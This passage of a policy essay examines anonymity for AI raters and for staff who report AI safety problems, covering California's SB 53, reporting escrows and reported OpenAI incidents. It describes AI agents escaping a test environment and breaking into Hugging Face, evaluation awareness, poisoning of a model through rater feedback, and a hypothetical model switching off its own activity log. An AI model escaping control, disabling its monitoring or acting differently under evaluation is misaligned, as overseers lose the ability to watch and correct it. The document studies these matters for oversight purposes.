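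Researchers have studied a related ability, evaluation awareness, more closely. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) distinguishes between a model inferring that the user wants to evaluate it and inferring that a question looks like part of a test. A model could make either inference without knowing who the evaluator is. A second model checked the first one's written reasoning for signs of both, and its labels matched a human annotator's in 47 of 50 cases. Developers could use the same method to search for evaluators' names, but it would miss cases where a model recognised someone without writing it down.

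Nobody appears to have shown that a model has recognised a particular human evaluator and changed its answers to suit her. A developer could test for this by sending the same questions from a well-known evaluator's account, worded by her, and from a stranger's account, worded by the stranger. Better answers to the evaluator would suggest that the model had recognised her, although her questions might simply be clearer.

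### The case for traceable raters

Developers have good reasons to track who gave which rating. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Identifying inconsistent raters requires knowing which answers came from the same person.

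Some raters are dishonest. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes how users who could only rate a model's answers made it spread false information to other users with a small amount of malicious feedback. Even well-meaning raters have a motive to mislead if they care about the result. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, in a standard model of RLHF, a rater can always move the system closer to her own view by exaggerating her preferences.

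Accountability may also make raters more careful, especially when they judge long technical answers. It improved one of Doyle's four measures of accuracy.

Most of these checks need only a stable number for each rater, not a name. A platform can keep the names while the developer sees only the numbers. *PrivacyAlign* used Prolific to limit each of its 599 raters to one batch of six items. This kind of limit also leaves less material for identifying raters. If a project needs more from each rater, the platform could issue new numbers for the next project, so that no public dataset builds up a profile of one person over several years. The developer then could not follow raters over time the way Kirk and colleagues did.

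Applying differential privacy to everything a rater contributes would also help against sabotage, because it limits how much any one person can change the model. It gives less protection against a group of saboteurs, and tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest that a strong limit would remove most of what honest raters contributed.

Checks for consistency and agreement can find careless raters but often miss those who are afraid to answer honestly. A contractor who always picks the answer she thinks the developer wants is consistent, and if enough of her colleagues do the same, she also agrees with the majority.

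## Staff reports about AI safety

A single truthful report from an engineer who watched a safety test go wrong can matter a great deal, because outsiders may have no other way to learn of it, whereas one insincere rating among thousands does little harm. A useful report has to include what happened and when, and those details can't be protected by adding random noise, as is done with ratings and survey scores.

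### What outsiders cannot see

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It published a technical account in August. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that weeks before the break-in, OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

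*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report about two OpenAI employees who emailed top executives. They worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security measures followed.

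Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to OpenAI before The New York Times published its story. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a second letter, which Casar and 19 colleagues sent in October. They complained that the company's reply of 31 August did not mention the two warnings, and cited The New York Times as their source for them. The newspaper had seen the emails and spoken to the workers, who did not have permission to talk publicly.

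An outside tester who probes a finished model can't find out that an executive turned down a request for better monitoring. Better software may replace some human reports about what models do. OpenAI says its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the Hugging Face events. But someone still has to read the flag and act on it, and only staff can say whether anyone did.

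To hide a report that a particular model switched off its own logs on a particular night, a reporting system would have to mix it with invented incidents, and somebody would have to investigate those too. Redaction can also hinder an investigation, because the details that point to the author are often the ones an investigator needs.

The people who write these reports are also unusually easy for AI systems to recognise. Many safety researchers publish papers, as do the conference reviewers whom Claude Fable 5.2 named more than half the time from a single unsigned review. If a researcher reports a concern internally, the recipient could use the staff list, years of the researcher's messages and some of the strongest AI models to try to identify them.

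### The anonymous process that California requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers "frontier developers", companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It requires those with annual revenue above $500 million to give certain employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting dangers anonymously. Employees must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

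The act doesn't define "anonymously", and it has no rule against working out who wrote a report or any rule about analysing the text with AI. A court might decide that a process isn't anonymous if the company uses a model to guess who wrote each report, but an employee would be relying on an unsettled argument.

Two of the act's safeguards also make a report's author easier to identify. The company must send her a monthly update on its investigation, so she needs some way to receive it, such as a login or a code, and each time she uses it she may write more text that could identify her. The company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a complaint, but it also shows the text to more people who know the staff. The act excludes only an officer or director whom the report accuses,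 so a senior friend of the accused may still read it.

The number of people who could have written a report may be small, even before anyone analyzes the writing. SB 53's reporting process is for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis by LawAI, notes that this could mean much of a company's workforce or only part of its safety team. According to the analysis, all employees can most likely use the process to report a breach of the law. A manager might guess who wrote a report if only 15 people can use the process, but knowing who is eligible would help much less if 300 can.

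LawAI also found that an employee may use the internal process if she acts in good faith, but the act bans retaliation against her only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation exists, which is harder to show. If the anonymity fails, an employee with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the process correctly, lose her job, and have no claim under that ban.

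### Reporting outside the company

A covered employee can instead report to California's attorney general or a federal authority. This channel is confidential rather than anonymous, because she may have to identify herself for them to follow up. The state exempts her report from public-records requests. From 2027 the attorney general will publish an annual summary of these reports, which must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality.

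The attorney general may also pass individual reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. Before doing so, the office must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. That list does not include the employee's confidentiality. Officials may protect it anyway, but the employee can't control who reads her report or which AI tools they use on it.

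The EU's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025. People can use it to report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act anonymously and answer follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. The developer doesn't run the inbox, so it can't trace the login, but it might still recognise who wrote a report if the office shared her account of events with the company. According to LawAI, the EU's whistleblower directive also protects whistleblowers' family members, which California's act does not. That could matter in the Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

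AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for employee protections in AI, runs a survey open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It calls the survey fully anonymous and promises "no metadata collection", which is hard to reconcile with its statement that it monitors metadata on how people complete the form to keep impostors out. For the same purpose, it says it asks trivial questions that only an insider could answer. Respondents don't have to name their employer, though their answers to these questions might suggest it.

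AIWI also sensibly advises people to use a personal device and a private network, and it offers a form they can reach through Tor, software that hides where a message came from. Neither Tor nor encryption can keep a writer anonymous if only one person could have written the text.

### How many people keep quiet

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82% of the AI workers surveyed said they had stayed silent in an internal meeting about a "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said it had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing company shares. Movchan Agency ran the survey and published it on its own blog in October 2026.

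The survey question is broader than the headline. An engineer who once let an inflated accuracy claim pass in a meeting counts towards the 82%, even if she has reported every safety problem she ever saw. The figure's usefulness also depends on how many people the agency asked, how it found them and whom it counted as AI workers. Without those facts, the figure shows that some people in the industry keep quiet for fear of the consequences, but it is only weak evidence of how many.

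Someone who won't speak up in a meeting in front of her boss might still write an unsigned report, so the survey supports having an anonymous channel. It doesn't show that AI has made anyone more afraid to use one.

HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* covers employees in general rather than those who build AI. In research by Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, 28% of respondents had seen an AI tool produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased at work. Three in ten said they felt unsafe raising such problems with their employer because they feared retaliation.

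The two OpenAI employees' emails to executives seem to have made no difference. In the decision model of speaking up, that lowers G, the good the next employee expects a warning to do. A company can therefore discourage reports without threatening anyone.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives both accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further detail. Korbak said the reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate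 the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their case. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for an unprecedented investigation, and they write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during it. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked that the access be removed but the IT department failed to do it, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about new model designs to the news site The Information.

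*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI answered the letter with an internal memo and a public statement. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at the AI safety group Redwood Research. This could be a sign of concealment or an ordinary habit among people who discuss sensitive work. The House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence.

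The public evidence doesn't show who is right. An employer may legitimately dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own version. Their former colleagues' candour, though, depends more on what they believe happened than on what did. The letter warns that if conduct that was normal last month can now end in dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Someone unsure whether a conversation with an evaluator is allowed has reason to avoid it, even if OpenAI acted fairly.

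The case concerns fear of speaking, not re-identification. The three worked under their own names, and neither side says AI was used to match an unsigned text to its author. If the account of the phones is accurate, it also shows that an employer can investigate its staff with older methods.

### Holding a report until another matches

One proposal for protecting insiders is for an outside body to hold each report unopened, or at least undisclosed, until a second person describes the same thing. Lawyers call this an information escrow. Callisto, an American nonprofit, uses a similar system for sexual assault, connecting survivors with help when two of them name the same perpetrator. For AI safety reports, a language model could detect when two people have described the same incident in different words.

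With an escrow, nobody has to go first, but many true reports are never matched with a second one. Suppose each person who knows about a problem independently has a 20% chance of reporting it directly to a regulator. The table compares direct reporting with an escrow that needs two reports, first if people are equally willing to use it and then if they are twice as willing.

| People who know | Regulator hears from at least one | Escrow gets two, at 20% each | Escrow gets two, at 40% each |
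|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 4% | 16% |
| 5 | 67% | 26% | 66% |
| 20 | 99% | 93% | over 99% |

With five witnesses, the escrow has to double people's willingness to report just to match the direct channel, and with two, doubling isn't nearly enough. Real colleagues talk to each other, so their decisions aren't independent, and two friends might agree to file together. Even so, an escrow works best for problems that many people know about, and only two or three people may know a company's worst secrets. In the Bangladeshi factories, too, waiting for a second complaint could have meant missing most cases.

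A company may also release a model before a match arrives. Matching wouldn't have helped at OpenAI, where two people complained, unless the escrow had sent their warnings to someone other than the executives who rejected them.

### One report, if the company knows who wrote it

Suppose a developer tests a new model for a week, and one night the model switches off its own activity log for 40 minutes. Five engineers see the gap. The company then publishes a safety summary stating that the model never interfered with monitoring. One of the five, a salaried engineer on the safety team, submits an unsigned report through the internal process, saying when the gap occurred and how long it lasted. A manager uses an AI system to compare the report with the five engineers' messages and correctly identifies her as the author.

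The internal process has now failed her. The directors may still read the report and correct the summary, so the report could achieve its purpose even though she was harmed. She and her colleagues are now less likely to submit unsigned reports.

An escrow would have held her report, and kept her name from the manager, until a second engineer filed one. The two reports would then have gone out together, and he could have identified both engineers as easily as he identified her. Two reports would have been harder to dismiss as one person's grudge. If nobody else had filed, she would have been safe, but the false summary would have gone uncorrected.

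The law protects the employee even if the company identifies her. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so she has good reason to believe the summary breaks the law, and the company may not retaliate against her for reporting it to the attorney general. If it fires her, she has to show that her report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway.

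A signed report makes it easier to prove what the company knew and when. If a report is unsigned, a manager can say he never knew who wrote it, and it may be hard to prove in court that he quietly used an AI system to find out. An engineer who expects to be identified may therefore be safer giving her name to the attorney general than reporting anonymously.

The protection has limits. California Assembly analysts noted that lawmakers had removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower provisions, although LawAI says AI companies often use contractors to test models for safety. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating, which is 0.002% of the lowest revenue at which a developer counts as large. A worker who sues can win damages, and a judge may order the company to stop retaliating before the case ends, taking into account how a dismissal might frighten other staff. But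 a law against retaliation by her employer won't stop other firms from quietly declining to hire her, which is the fear Movchan's respondents mentioned most.

Interviews by independent evaluators could protect her without random noise. Suppose evaluators talk privately to everyone on the team each quarter and can also read the test logs. The engineer mentions the missing 40 minutes, and the evaluators check the log and cite it in their finding. The manager knows she spoke to them, because everyone did, but he can't tell whether they learned of the gap from her, one of the other four, or the log. She can plausibly deny reporting it, and the evaluators have stronger evidence than her word.

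Staff interviews work only if evaluators choose whom to see and the company doesn't record the conversations. Evaluators also need access to the logs, which a developer can refuse. Korbak and colleagues write that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access, and they urge the company not to use their dismissal as a reason to back out. SB 53 would do little to protect interviewed staff, because its retaliation ban covers reports to government authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to private evaluators. If Korbak's account of his dismissal is right, contact with an evaluator can put a researcher's job at risk.
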